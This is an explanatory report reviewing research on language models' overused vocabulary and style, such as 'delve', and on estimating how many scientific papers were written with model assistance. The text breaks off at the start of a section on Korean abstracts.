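# Do people pick up the vocabulary and style of language models, and what does that show?

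## What does it mean for people to pick up a language model's words?

Since 2023, a group of English words, the best known being the verb "delve", has become much more common in the abstracts of scientific papers. The likely cause is the spread of large language models, which are programs trained on enormous quantities of human writing to produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. OpenAI released one of these, ChatGPT, to the public on 30 November 2022, and it had more than 100 million users within two months. Many scientists have used it to draft, translate or polish their prose.

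In the last days of March 2024 and on the first of April, Jeremy Nguyen, Philip Shapira and Patrick Koppenburg each posted online about the sudden rise of such words in research papers. The linguists Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, then examined 26.7 million abstracts in PubMed, a public database of biomedical literature. "Delves" rose nearly seventyfold, from 0.21 occurrences per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in the first months of 2024. "Underscores" rose from 4.5 to 45.2, and "intricate" from 6.2 to 44.2. Words do jump like this when events give people a reason to use them, as "omicron" did during the COVID-19 pandemic, but no such event explains the rise of "delve".

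### Three ways a word can reach an audience

A rise in the count doesn't show who chose the word. A model may have written or edited the text, and the author perhaps never thought of "delve" but let it stand. A speaker may read the word from a script that a model helped write, as can happen in a conference talk or a prepared lecture. Or a person may choose the word without a model's help, for example in conversation. Only this last case is uptake, a change in someone's own usage; the other two are uses of a tool.

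Written text often doesn't show whether a person or a model chose a word. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, call this problem "human-authorship indeterminacy" because linguists can no longer assume that a person chose the words in much recent writing. Someone who has read a hundred polished abstracts may well type "delve" on her own, which would be uptake, but her "delve" looks the same on the page as one that ChatGPT inserted. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, also note that a word can enter a text without entering the writer's vocabulary. Both groups therefore turned to unscripted podcasts, where they found increases in such words.

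Someone who uses "delve" without a model's help may not have picked it up from one, because people used the word long before 2022. Juzek warned in the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* that "causality is really hard to show", and the article adds that an abstract containing "delve" was not necessarily written by someone who used ChatGPT. A single use is weak evidence, so researchers need to compare total counts with a baseline.

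Measuring how much language models changed people's use of a word requires a counterfactual, an estimate of how often people would have used the word if nobody had released a language model. The simplest counterfactual is the word's frequency in an earlier year, as in Juzek and Ward's comparison with 2020. This estimate is too low if the word was already becoming more common, as almost all the words on their list were. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a word appeared in 1% of abstracts in 2020 and that this share had been growing by a tenth each year. By 2024 it would have reached about 1.5% without ChatGPT. An observed 3% would then be three times the 2020 level but only about twice the counterfactual. More careful methods extend the earlier trend, or track other words whose frequency used to rise and fall with that of the word being studied.

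### Finding the words a model overuses

A marker word is a word that a language model uses much more often than people did before the model existed. The comparison uses older writing because recent human writing may already contain the model's words, which would make the model's word use look more ordinary than it is.

Juzek and Ward used two tests to find their marker words. They first took the words whose use had risen most in PubMed between 2020 and 2024, discarding those with an obvious explanation, until they had 50. Then they had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from the summaries, and they looked for words that were significantly more frequent in the new abstracts than in the originals. Twenty-one words passed both tests. The use of "mash", for example, had grown tenfold for no apparent reason, but the second test excluded it because ChatGPT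 does not overuse it.

Yakura and colleagues used a more direct comparison. They asked several GPT models to edit texts that people had written before ChatGPT, using requests an ordinary user might type, such as "polish this," "improve this," or "rephrase this for clarity." A revision is supposed to keep the content of the original, so if a word appears in far more revisions than originals, the model has added it.

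Their unit of counting is the document. A word's document frequency is the share of documents that contain it at least once, so an abstract with five "delves" weighs the same as an abstract with one. This measures how widely a word is in use, and it is less sensitive to long or repetitive texts than a count of occurrences would be. A word missing from one side would cause trouble later, when it comes to taking logarithms, so the calculation adds one to both parts of the fraction:

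p = (documents containing the word + 1) / (all documents + 1)

The next step turns shares into odds. The odds of a word are the share of documents that have it divided by the share that do not, p / (1 − p). The log-odds ratio compares the two sets of texts:

log-odds ratio = ln[p(edited) / (1 − p(edited))] − ln[p(original) / (1 − p(original))]

Zero means the word is equally common in both. A positive value means the model adds the word more than it removes it, and a negative value means the reverse.

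After GPT-3.5 revised abstracts from the preprint server arXiv, the odds that an abstract contained "delve" were about 380 times those for the originals, a log-odds ratio of about 5.9. If 0.1% of the originals contained the word (again an invented figure), their odds would be 0.001 / 0.999, or roughly 0.001. Multiplying by 380 gives odds of about 0.38 for the revisions, which is a share of 0.38 / 1.38, or about 28%. The ratio of odds differs from the ratio of documents, though the two are close for rare words. If half of the originals had contained the word, the same odds ratio would have raised the share from 50% to 99.7%, slightly less than double.

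This figure comes from one model and one collection of texts, and later GPT models favour "delve" far less. People used ChatGPT in many ways, and nobody has a record of which model and request were used for which published abstract. The GPT score is meant to account for this uncertainty. It covers 27 combinations of three collections of scientific abstracts (arXiv, bioRxiv and *Nature*), three models (GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4-turbo) and the three requests. Yakura and colleagues drew random weights for the collections, then for the models within each collection, then for the requests within each pairing of collection and model, with no mixture favoured in advance. Each draw represents one possible pattern of ChatGPT use. For each draw, they used the weights to average the word's document frequency, once for the originals and once for the revisions, and computed the log-odds ratio of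 the two averages. They did this 1,000 times, and the median result is the word's GPT score.

"Delve" has the highest score, above 4, meaning its odds are at least 55 times higher after editing. "Underscore", "comprehend", "bolster", "boast", "meticulous" and a few others score above 2.5, meaning at least twelvefold odds. The wording of the request hardly changes the ranking. The kind of text matters much more, mostly because people's word choices vary with it. People seldom write "underscore" in essays, for example, so a model that inserts it everywhere differs more from human writers there.

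A list of marker words depends on the model, the task and the kind of text used to produce it. In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, Juzek (2026) gave GPT-4.1-mini the first halves of sentences from news texts and compared its continuations with the halves that journalists had written. Counting only the first twelve words of each continuation, he found "additionally" in 421 of the model's 100,000 English continuations and none of the human ones, and "emphasize" in 5,180 of the model's and 16 of the human ones. "Delve" is not in the top ten. The model's continuations can differ from the journalists' in subject as well as wording, so an entry such as "conservationist" may reflect what they tend to be about.

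### Where the preferences come from

It is odd that models have marker words at all. A model learns from human text to predict human text, and one would expect roughly human frequencies to come out. But the prediction stage is only the start of training. Developers usually go on to fine-tune the model on sample dialogues so that it answers questions, and then comes preference tuning. In the classic arrangement a human rater sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one, again and again, and the developer adjusts the model so that answers like the winners become more likely. (The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A newer one, direct preference optimisation, uses the same kind of judgements without the reinforcement learning.)

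In their 2024 paper, Juzek and Ward say language models might overuse certain words because of the original training text, the sample dialogues, the model's design, the algorithms around it, the request for scientific prose in particular, the raters' judgements, or some mixture of these.

Training text seemed an unlikely source of the marker words, which were far more frequent in ChatGPT's abstracts than in human abstracts, Wikipedia, or a large corpus made up mostly of news. This evidence is indirect because OpenAI has not published what ChatGPT was trained on, but it would be hard to find a body of text in which "delve" is as common as it is in ChatGPT's writing. The journalist Alex Hern suggested in 2024 that the words came from the raters' English, for instance Nigerian English. Juzek and Ward found no sign of this in the International Corpus of English, which has samples of many national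 varieties. But most of those samples have only about a million words, in which a rare verb may appear a handful of times or not at all, so Juzek and Ward could have missed a moderate difference.

Juzek and Ward tested whether a model's design explains its style by comparing two versions of Meta's Llama 2 that share the same design. The base version has been through the prediction stage only, while the chat version has also had fine-tuning and preference tuning. They measured how surprising each version found human abstracts and ChatGPT's rewrites of them, with lower scores meaning less surprising. The base version scored 1.616 on the human texts and 1.633 on the rewrites, almost no difference. The chat version scored 1.051 and 0.886, so it found ChatGPT's prose markedly more predictable. The design is therefore probably not what makes this sort of prose natural to a model, and the later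 training stages are a more likely cause. But the measure covers everything about the rewrites, not just their marker words.

Juzek and Ward also tested whether human raters prefer these words. In an online study, 201 participants in India chose between abstracts with and without marker words. They showed no significant preference overall, but tended to choose the other abstract when "delve" appeared in the opening sentence. Juzek and Ward suspected that participants had already learned to associate the word with ChatGPT. They also thought that forcing ChatGPT to use given words had produced worse abstracts.

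Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, repeated the exercise with a better design. They gave the base and tuned versions of a newer, small Llama model the first halves of 9,853 abstracts from 2020 and had each version continue them. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base version's continuations and 51.4 times in the tuned version's. After tuning, 814 words were significantly more frequent, and 813 of them were also more frequent than in the original second halves written by people. The list includes 28 of the 32 words that earlier studies had singled out. This is good evidence that the overuse arises after the prediction stage. We cannot tell from it alone whether preference tuning or fine-tuning on dialogues is responsible, because the tuned version has had both, though Juzek and Ward argue that nobody has tied fine-tuning to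 overused words.

Companies often hire raters in poorer countries, so to imitate the rating work, the study recruited 400 people from places such as Nigeria, Kenya and the Philippines, nine in ten of them from Africa. For each of 30 scientific topics, participants chose between two model-written abstracts of equal length, one rich in the words that tuning had promoted and one poor in them. The 21 most notorious words were left out. After exclusions that removed almost half of the participants, 4,039 ratings remained, and participants chose the word-rich version in 52.4% of them.

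The 52.4% lean may be real, but these data alone do not establish it. The main test puts the probability of so large a lean arising by chance at under 1%, but it treats every rating as independent, even though the same people rated many pairs and the same pairs came up over a hundred times. A second analysis in the paper allows for differences between people and between pairs. Its reported coefficient (0.524) and test statistic (33.2, measured against zero) imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which places the result only one and a half standard errors from an even split. The hypothesis does predict a tiny lean, since training on huge numbers of judgements could magnify it. Pairs with the word "nuanced" leaned the other way, at 46.6%, against 54.5% for the rest, perhaps because that word too had become notorious.

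If raters do like these words, it is still unclear why. Raters tend to be young, and the words were already becoming more common, so the models may be spreading a younger generation's taste. Or the preference may come from the work itself, since a tired rater skimming an unfamiliar text may take an impressive word as a sign of quality. Juzek and Ward could not tell which explanation was right, and they could not rule out that raters preferred the abstracts with more of these words for some other reason, such as sentence structure.

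The clearest case of a reward producing a verbal habit comes from OpenAI, which had access to its own training records. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT developed a habit of mentioning goblins. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in its answers rose by 175% and that of "gremlin" by 52%. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality for the chatbot, and this setting produced 2.5% of all responses but two thirds of the mentions of goblins. OpenAI then examined the reward signal it had used to train the personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, answers that mentioned a creature scored higher than answers to the same problem that didn't. The habit also grew by nearly the same proportion in answers given without the Nerdy setting, although the reward applied only within it. This doesn't show that "delve" spread the same way, because a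 reward for playfulness differs from the judgments of many people rating summaries. But it does show that a small bias in training rewards, which nobody intended or noticed, can create a visible habit of vocabulary that spreads beyond the setting where it began.

### Grammar and rhetoric

Vocabulary is the easiest thing to count, but language models also differ from people in how they build sentences. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) gave six models the first 500 words of some 12,000 human texts, from academic articles to television scripts, and asked for 500 more in the same style. They then compared the results with how the original texts continued. OpenAI's GPT-4o used present participial clauses ("evading the blow, he dances away") 5.3 times as often as people did, and nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development", about twice as often.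 It used the passive without a named agent half as often. It also used "tapestry" in 23% of its texts, whatever the genre. The base versions of Llama 3 stayed close to human rates on most of these measures, but the tuned versions did not, which agrees with what Juzek and Ward found for single words. Making the model larger did not remove the difference.

Models also shift writing towards nouns when they edit it. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language (2026)*, essays written with a model had half as many pronouns as essays that people wrote alone, and 14% more nouns. Even when asked for minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31 to 56% and increased adjectives by 40 to 87%. People revising essays typically changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5%. A writer who asks only for light corrections can therefore get back a less personal text.

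Other supposed signatures hold up less well against a human baseline. Many readers now take the long dash as a sign of ChatGPT. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 used 10.6 of them per thousand words, against a human average of 3.2, but individual human samples ranged from 0.3 to 17.1, and Meta's Llama models used none. Amateur detectives also often look for the contrast in which a writer denies one thing to assert a grander one ("This is not a course. It is a journey."). Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, counted this contrast in texts by three of Anthropic's Claude models. The models used it 33.5 times per ten thousand words in speeches, against 14.9 in human speeches, but only 1.3 times in informal answers to questions, against 8.2 for people. There was no real difference in journalism and encyclopedia articles. The samples are small, the human speeches are by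 figures such as Lincoln and Jefferson, and Boggia acknowledges that neither difference would survive a correction for the number of tests. The results still caution against assuming that models favour this contrast in every kind of writing.

The habits also change as training changes. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) studied nine leading or near-leading models of 2026. All nine gave verbs that normally need a living subject to lifeless things ("this asymmetry bites") more often than human writers did. All nine also used rare word combinations more often, and most piled up nouns in front of other nouns. To check that the models had alternatives, the researchers machine-translated the models' sentences into Japanese and back, which roughly keeps the meaning but changes the wording. Most of the odd features became less frequent. In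 the Olmo family of open models, rare word combinations increased from the base version to the instruction-tuned version, and again to the version trained for reasoning.

Clark and colleagues suspect that dense phrasing comes from training on mathematics and code, which developers now use in addition to human raters. In this training a program can check the answer and no reader has to enjoy the prose, so any added pressure to be brief would favour short, dense phrasing. They tested part of this by rewarding a small model for turning structured data into English sentences while penalising length. The model began to use the shorter of two equivalent constructions more often, for example by dropping an optional "that", and did the same with similar constructions that were not in its training. It rarely did so with unrelated constructions. The experiment shows that a length penalty can alter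 a model's grammar, but it remains a conjecture that this happened in the large commercial models, whose training is secret. A length penalty would not explain "delve" in any case, since human raters tend to reward longer answers. The trend is also not uniform, as Claude Opus 5.5, one of the newest models in the study, scored lower than its predecessor on 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult features.

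### From a model's habits to human thought

There is good evidence that language models have distinctive habits of wording, although some popular examples are weak and the causes are only partly known. The case for any larger effect on people rests on further claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

People first have to be exposed to the models' language, either in their own chats or through what others publish with a model's help, so even someone who has never opened ChatGPT may read its phrasing every day. They then have to change their own wording as a result. This is uptake, and counting "delve" in journal abstracts cannot establish it. Someone can also start saying "delve into" instead of "look into" without changing her opinions, so a claim about influence on thought needs a measure of opinions or ideas as well as a word count. Finally, the changed language has to return to the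 models as training data. If it does, developers who collect human writing to train the next model will also collect some of the last model's habits.

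## How much of scientific writing shows the models' vocabulary?

Researchers have tracked the models' vocabulary more closely in scientific papers than in any other kind of writing. Databases hold millions of dated papers going back long before ChatGPT. Counts of the models' words in these papers also give an idea of how often scientists encounter them through reading alone.

### Counting the excess

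Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, borrowed their method from epidemiology. During the COVID-19 pandemic, epidemiologists measured excess mortality, the difference between the number of deaths and the number expected from earlier years. Excess vocabulary is likewise the use of a word above the level predicted by its trend before 2023.

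They took 15.1 million English-language PubMed abstracts from 2010 to 2024 and calculated each word's frequency, the share of abstracts containing it, for each year. For the 26,657 words common enough to analyse, they drew a straight line through the 2021 and 2022 frequencies and extended it to 2024 to get an expected frequency. In an invented example, a word that appeared in 2% of abstracts in 2021 and 2.5% in 2022 would have an expected frequency of 3.5% in 2024. They left out 2023 because models might already have affected it. If a word had become rarer between 2021 and 2022, they kept its expected frequency at the 2022 level, which makes any excess over it look smaller.

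They then calculated the ratio and the difference between the observed and expected frequencies. The ratio makes increases in rare words easier to see. "Delves," for example, appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. The difference, in percentage points, is more useful for words that were already common in biomedical abstracts, such as "potential," whose frequency in 2024 was 5.2 points above expectation.

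The gap also puts a lower bound on the share of abstracts that are LLM-assisted, meaning that a large language model (LLM) wrote, translated or edited at least part of them. In 2024, about five more abstracts in every 100 contained "potential" than the old trend predicts. If models caused that whole excess, they worked on at least about five in every 100 abstracts. The true share may be much higher, since a model can edit an abstract without adding "potential", or edit one that already contained it.

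A single word identifies few of the assisted abstracts, so Kobak and colleagues counted abstracts that contained at least one word from a list. They made two lists with no words in common. The first had 291 rarer words, each in fewer than 2% of abstracts, and gave a gap of 13.6 points. The second had ten common words, including "crucial", "insights" and "within", which they picked by hand to make the gap as wide as possible, and gave a gap of 13.4 points. They averaged the two and concluded that models had processed at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts, or about 200,000 papers a year. Both lists can miss the same assisted abstracts, so the true share could be well above 13.5% even though the lists agree.

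Kobak and colleagues repeated the analysis for every year from 2013 to see whether vocabulary often changes this much. Until 2019, no word had a gap of more than one percentage point. There were then up to 190 excess words a year during the pandemic, and 454 in 2024. They sorted all these words by hand, without knowing the year of each, into content words, which are tied to a subject, and style words, which fit any subject. Almost all the excess words from the pandemic were content words, such as "respiratory" and "remdesivir". In 2024 almost all were style words, and two thirds of those style words were verbs.

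The pandemic's effect was also smaller. "Covid", "pandemic", "coronavirus" and "sars" together had a gap of 6.9 points in 2021, about half the 2024 figure.

### From a lower bound to an estimate

In August 2026, two members of the same team published a stronger method with a new colleague. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most Biomedical Publications Show Signs of LLM-Assisted Writing*, treat any collection of papers as a mixture of assisted and unassisted ones. Let b be the share of papers that are assisted, p_human the share of unassisted papers that contain a given word, and p_LLM the share of assisted papers that contain it. The share of all papers with the word, q, is then

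q = (1 − b) × p_human + b × p_LLM

Subtracting p_human from both sides leaves

q − p_human = b × (p_LLM − p_human)

and dividing by the bracket gives the share of assisted papers:

b = (q − p_human) / (p_LLM − p_human)

Researchers can find q by counting, and they can estimate p_human by extending the old trend, here a straight line through the years 2018 to 2022. They cannot observe p_LLM, because nobody knows which papers are the assisted ones. But no word can appear in more than 100% of papers, so p_LLM is at most 1. Putting 1 in its place makes the denominator as large as it can be, and the result as small as it can be:

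b ≥ (q − p_human) / (1 − p_human)

Holzwarth and colleagues illustrate this with the word "these". In December 2025 it appeared in 50% of abstracts, against an expected 33%. By the older method, this 17-point gap would mean that at least 17% of abstracts were assisted. But 33% of abstracts would have contained "these" anyway, so a model could add it only to the other 67%. The new formula therefore divides 0.17 by 0.67, which raises the lower bound to about 25%.

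As before, a list of words catches more assisted abstracts than a single word does. Holzwarth and colleagues started from the 379 style words of the earlier study. The 200 rarest give a lower bound of only 11% on the share of assisted abstracts in December 2025, because many assisted abstracts contain none of them. But if the list includes too many common words, almost every human paper contains at least one. Then p_human is close to 1, and a small error in the trend changes the result a lot.

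They tried 19 cut-offs for how common a listed word could be and, among those with a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points, chose the one that gave the highest bound. Nearly every paper contains a word from the resulting list, so nearly every assisted paper must too, and 1 is a fair substitute for p_LLM. They therefore present the result as an estimate of b instead of a lower bound. They also tested the procedure on simulated collections of 100,000 texts with known values of b, and its estimates were always within two percentage points of the true value.

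### Results for full papers

Holzwarth and colleagues applied the method to 1,194,287 papers from PubMed Central, an archive of full-text biomedical papers. They estimate that 19% of papers showed signs of assistance from language models in 2023, 52% in 2024 and 77% in 2025. The estimate for December 2025 is 89%, and for abstracts alone it is 68%.

The collection is large, but it contains only open-access papers with the usual sequence of Introduction, Methods, Results and Discussion, so it may not represent biomedicine, let alone science as a whole.

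The 89% is the share of papers that count as assisted, meaning that a model left its vocabulary somewhere in the text. A typical paper in the collection has about 5,000 words. Because longer sections give a model more chances to leave a trace, Holzwarth and colleagues compared sections using a random 255-word sample from each. In December 2025, 68% of the samples from Discussion sections showed signs of assistance, compared with 32% of those from Methods sections and 40% of those from anywhere in the paper.

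They conclude that authors are twice as likely to use a model for a passage in the Discussion as for one in the Methods. This may overstate the difference, because their word list comes from abstracts, where authors argue for the importance of their findings, as they do in a Discussion. Words like "crucial" are less likely to appear when a model edits a description of reagents and doses, so the method may miss more of the model use in Methods sections.

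The differences between countries are larger still. Holzwarth and colleagues, who assign each paper to a country by its first author's affiliation, estimate that language models assisted 85% of South Korean papers in 2025, 82% of Chinese papers, 39% of American papers and 28% of British ones. The figure is 37% across all countries where most people are native English speakers and 72% across the rest.

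In 2022, 92% of papers from the English-speaking countries contained at least one word from a fixed list of 251 marker words, compared with 79% of papers from elsewhere. By 2025, the shares were 96% and 95%. By this measure, papers from non-English-speaking countries had converged on native usage. But no share can exceed 100%, so two groups near that limit will look alike even if one uses the words far more often on each page.

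The same figures point to a weakness in the estimator. Its formula assumes that authors who use models would otherwise have used the listed words as often as everyone else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all papers come from authors who would have used a listed word in 50% of their papers, but who now use a model that puts one in every paper. The other half come from authors who use no model and have a listed word in 90% of their papers. The expected frequency is then 70% and the observed frequency is 95%, so the formula gives 0.25 / 0.30, or 83%, when the true share of assisted papers is 50%.

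The simulation could not reveal this problem, because it assigned assistance to texts at random. In the real collection, the heaviest users do seem to be the authors who used these words least, but the resulting error looks modest. With the fixed word list, the estimate for all papers in 2025 is 68%, while the average of the two language groups' estimates, weighted by number of papers, is about 61%. This comparison is rough, because the paper counts cover all years and omit papers with no recorded country. The simple gap is not subject to the error from heavy users' lower use of these words.

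### Why other estimates are lower

Most other estimates for English-language science are well below those of Holzwarth and colleagues. Gray (2025), in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, searched the full texts in Dimensions, a database that covers all fields of research. Gray counted the papers that contained at least two of eight marker words, then projected the count for 2024 by assuming that its fastest yearly growth before 2023 had continued for two more years. The actual count exceeded this projection by about 731,000 papers, or 12% of the year's output. As a check, Gray did the same with "red", "blue" and "yellow", words there is no reason to expect models to overuse, and found no surplus. Kousha and Thelwall (2025), in *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?*, found that the share of PubMed Central papers containing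 forms of a single verb, "underscore", rose by some 16 percentage points, from 3.6% in 2022 to about 20% in 2024.

Both results are frequency gaps, so they are lower bounds. For 2024 abstracts, the gap method gave 13.5% and the new estimator gives 31%. Most of that difference probably comes from the method, though the two collections are not identical. The estimate rises from 31% for abstracts to 52% for full papers, because authors have more places to use a model in a longer text. It then rose from 52% to 89% between 2024 and December 2025.

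Other researchers measure p_LLM directly instead of replacing it with 1. They have a model write or rewrite scientific text, count its words, and find the mixture of human and machine writing that best fits the published papers. *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.12 million papers and preprints and estimated the share of machine writing in computer-science abstracts at about 22% in September 2024. Such estimates depend heavily on which model is used and what it is asked to do. For computer-science abstracts in early 2024, an earlier paper by the same group gave 18%, while Geng and Trotta gave 35%.

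Kyle Siler's 2026 estimate, 57% of 2025 papers from four publishers, comes closest to the new figures. Siler compared how often marker words occurred per thousand words before and after 2022. Holzwarth and colleagues think this estimate is too low as well, because Siler calculated it as if human and machine rates never overlapped.

| Source | Texts | Period | Assisted share | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
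| Gray | Full papers, all fields | 2024 | 12% | Frequency gap |
| Kobak and colleagues | Biomedical abstracts | 2024 | At least 13.5% | Frequency gap |
| Liang and colleagues | Computer-science abstracts | September 2024 | About 22% | Mixture with model-written text |
| Siler | Full papers, four publishers | 2025 | 57% | Overlap of word rates |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Biomedical abstracts | 2024 | 31% | New estimator |
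| Holzwarth and colleagues | Full biomedical papers | 2024 | 52% | New estimator |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Full biomedical papers | 2025 | 77% | New estimator |

Surveys offer some independent support. Holzwarth and colleagues cite a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley in which over 70% of respondents used language models for help with writing, which fits their estimate of 77% for that year. The fit is looser for 2024, when 28% of researchers in a *Nature* survey had used a model to edit a paper, against an estimate of 52%. But the share of papers can be higher than the share of researchers, because most papers have several authors, any of whom may have used a model. Some respondents may also prefer not to admit using one.

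Few authors disclose their use of language models. Abrishami, in *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools*, found an acknowledgement in 17% of biology preprints, and Gray found only 1,551 among about 2.6 million journal articles from 2024. Still, disclosures let researchers check marker words against known use. *Lexical Diffusion* compared articles in one ophthalmology journal that did and did not disclose AI writing assistance. Marker words were denser in the Discussion sections of the articles with disclosures, while a set of ordinary academic words showed no detectable difference. This is good evidence that the words track real use, but it doesn't establish how to convert a word count into a percentage of papers.

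### If people's own usage has changed

All these estimates depend on p_human, a counterfactual frequency that no one has been able to observe since November 2022. According to a recent preprint quoted in telescoper's (2026) astronomy blog post *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?*, researchers can count words almost perfectly but need a statistical model to supply this frequency, and "every estimate in this literature rests on the model chosen for it".

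Holzwarth and colleagues assume that unassisted authors have kept to the trend of 2018 to 2022. If these authors have picked up the models' vocabulary, the formula counts that as machine assistance.

A small change of this kind could lower the estimate considerably. In 2025, 95% of papers contained a word from the fixed list, and the estimate of 68% implies an expected frequency of about 84% for unassisted authors. If those authors had picked up enough of the models' vocabulary to raise that figure to 89%, the formula would give 0.06 / 0.11, or about 55%, which is some 13 points lower.

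Estimates from lists with more common words are even more sensitive to errors in the expected frequency. Lee (2026) rebuilt the estimator for Korean in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, a working paper whose English text an AI agent wrote. With a list that 94% of abstracts would have matched even without language models, a one-point error in the expected frequency moved the result by three points.

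Kobak and colleagues had already acknowledged that their method cannot separate machine editing from people picking up the words themselves. Holzwarth and colleagues reply that changes in people's own vocabulary are probably "smaller and slower" than the effects of direct editing. They add that some authors now avoid the best-known marker words. This lowers the estimate, while people picking up the words raises it, and they don't know which effect is stronger. Their claim about people's own vocabulary is plausible, since the words rose within two years of ChatGPT's release and many researchers say they use models to edit, but neither paper tests it.

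Marker words increasingly appear together in the same papers, which gives the reply some support. Kousha and Thelwall found that the correlation between a paper's use of "underscore" and its use of "pivotal" rose from almost nothing (0.03) in 2022 to 0.45 in 2024. The share of papers that used "underscore" six or more times also rose more than a hundredfold between 2022 and 2025. A model that edits a whole paper would add many such words at once, whereas a reader might pick them up one at a time. But an author could also adopt the whole style without help, and Kousha and Thelwall say that their results cannot distinguish this from text that a model generated or edited.

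The assumption also becomes less safe each year. Holzwarth and colleagues acknowledge that a straight line becomes less reliable the further they extend it, and people read more of the models' prose over time. This makes their estimates for 2025 more open to doubt than those for 2023.

Lee reports that Topaz and Bahl argue that a shift in vocabulary is not a calibrated measure of how many papers were written with a model's help, and that researchers should not use it to explain who relies on models and why. To calibrate it, researchers would need papers for which the use of models is known, to learn how many marker words a given kind of assistance leaves behind. That number may vary between groups. Kobak and colleagues themselves suggest that native English speakers may use models as often as others but be better at spotting and deleting unnatural words. In that case, the difference between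 Britain and South Korea would partly reflect how authors edit a model's suggestions, not only how often they use models.

Lee accepts the objection and gives a lower bound as the main result, because a bound doesn't require calibration. The bound still assumes that the old trend held. The objection weakens comparisons between countries or sections more than it weakens the finding that assistance is common, which several methods and surveys support.

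### A marker word and a single author

Excess mortality can show that a heatwave killed thousands of people without showing which deaths it caused. Word counts have the same limit. Thelwall and Kousha (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, offer a way to see how much a single word reveals. They counted 80 suspect terms in 1.25 million articles from the publisher MDPI and calculated, for each term,

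p(LLM | term) = (share of articles in 2025 − share in 2021) / share in 2025

If models caused the whole increase in a term's use, the probability that the term in a 2025 article came from a model is the increase divided by the term's 2025 share. "Underscores" rose from 0.8% of articles to 22.8%, which gives 97%. "Crucial" rose from 29.8% to 60.6%, which gives only 51%. The probability for "delve" is 78%, but it would have been about 90% in 2024, before the word's use fell, so a word's value as evidence can change within a year.

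Even a 97% probability is not enough to accuse any one author of using a model. About 60,000 of the MDPI articles from 2025 contain "underscores", and at the 2021 rate, around 2,000 of them would have contained it without a model's help. The probability is also that high only if none of the increase came from people who had adopted the word themselves. If a fifth of it did, the probability would fall to 77%.

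The probability is also an average over all authors. Someone who was already writing "underscores" in 2015 is much more likely than the average author to have chosen it herself. Finding several marker words in one article is stronger evidence, but an investigator can't multiply their probabilities as if the words were independent, because a person who favours one formal word may well favour others. Even an investigator who correctly guesses that an author used a model can't tell from these words whether it wrote the whole article or translated a paragraph.

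## Does the change reach other languages, other kinds of writing and sentence structure?

Almost all the evidence on scientific papers comes from English, and most of it is counts of single words. Researchers have since studied other languages, news and web pages, and features of style that a word list misses.

### News in 34 languages

In the study described earlier for English, Juzek had GPT-4.1-mini finish journalists' half-sentences in 34 languages. For each language he used up to 100,000 sentences from 2020 and 2021, taken from the WMT News Crawl, a collection of text from news websites. A word's score is the natural logarithm of the number of model endings that contain it divided by the number of human endings that do, with 0.5 added to each count to avoid dividing by zero. "Additionally" appears in 421 model endings and no human ones, so it scores ln(421.5 / 0.5), or 6.74.

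The preferred words had similar meanings across languages. Among the 200 highest-scoring words in each language, Juzek found verbs meaning "emphasise" or "highlight" in 24 of the 34 languages, including German *betonen* and Chinese 强调. Nouns for "importance" or "priority" appeared in 20 languages and adjectives for "innovative" in 18. He suggests that models may learn these preferences mostly from English and carry them over to words with related meanings in other languages. The preferences also vary by developer. In English, GPT-4.1-mini's scores correlated at 0.85 with those of Anthropic's Claude Haiku, but only at 0.46 with those of Google's Gemini.

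Juzek then added up the use of each language's top 20 words in real news from 2020–2021 and from 2023–2024. The total rose in 26 languages and fell in eight, and the average change was +15.1%. For comparison, he chose 20 words per language that the model and the journalists had used about equally often, and their use fell by 4.5% on average. GPT-4.1-mini came out after this news was published, but its scores correlate at 0.86 or more with those of the GPT models people were using in 2023 and 2024.

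Romanian had the largest rise, 88.9%, followed by German with 70.8%; English rose by 25.5%. These changes are small compared with those in scientific English, where "delves" rose nearly seventyfold. Juzek suggests the changes may be smaller because journalists usually write in a language they know very well. The average drops to 9.9% when the list includes the top 50 words instead of the top 20.

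The steepest falls were in Persian (33.2%), Japanese (29.9%) and Korean (22.2%), possibly because the websites behind the collection changed. The News Crawl holds shuffled sentences with no record of where each one appeared, so Juzek cannot tell whether the same newspapers changed their wording or the collection drew on different ones. But if a change of sources can lower the count by a third, it can also raise it by as much. The comparison words only partly control for this, because a shift from match reports to business news, for example, would bring in more "innovative" products and more executives "emphasising" things without any influence from language models.

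The figure for any one language is therefore weak evidence. The overall pattern is more convincing, because the marker words did better than the comparison words in 28 of the 34 languages, and changes of source would probably not favour them so widely. In ten languages with data back to 2012, Juzek also tracked selected words for care, emphasis and importance. On average, their use stayed fairly steady until 2022 and then climbed.

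Juzek also cites two studies of other kinds of language. In 2025, Fitterer and colleagues found more LLM-style vocabulary in English news but no clear sign that articles had become more alike. In 2026, Mofaddel reported a shift in political speech.

### Korean abstracts

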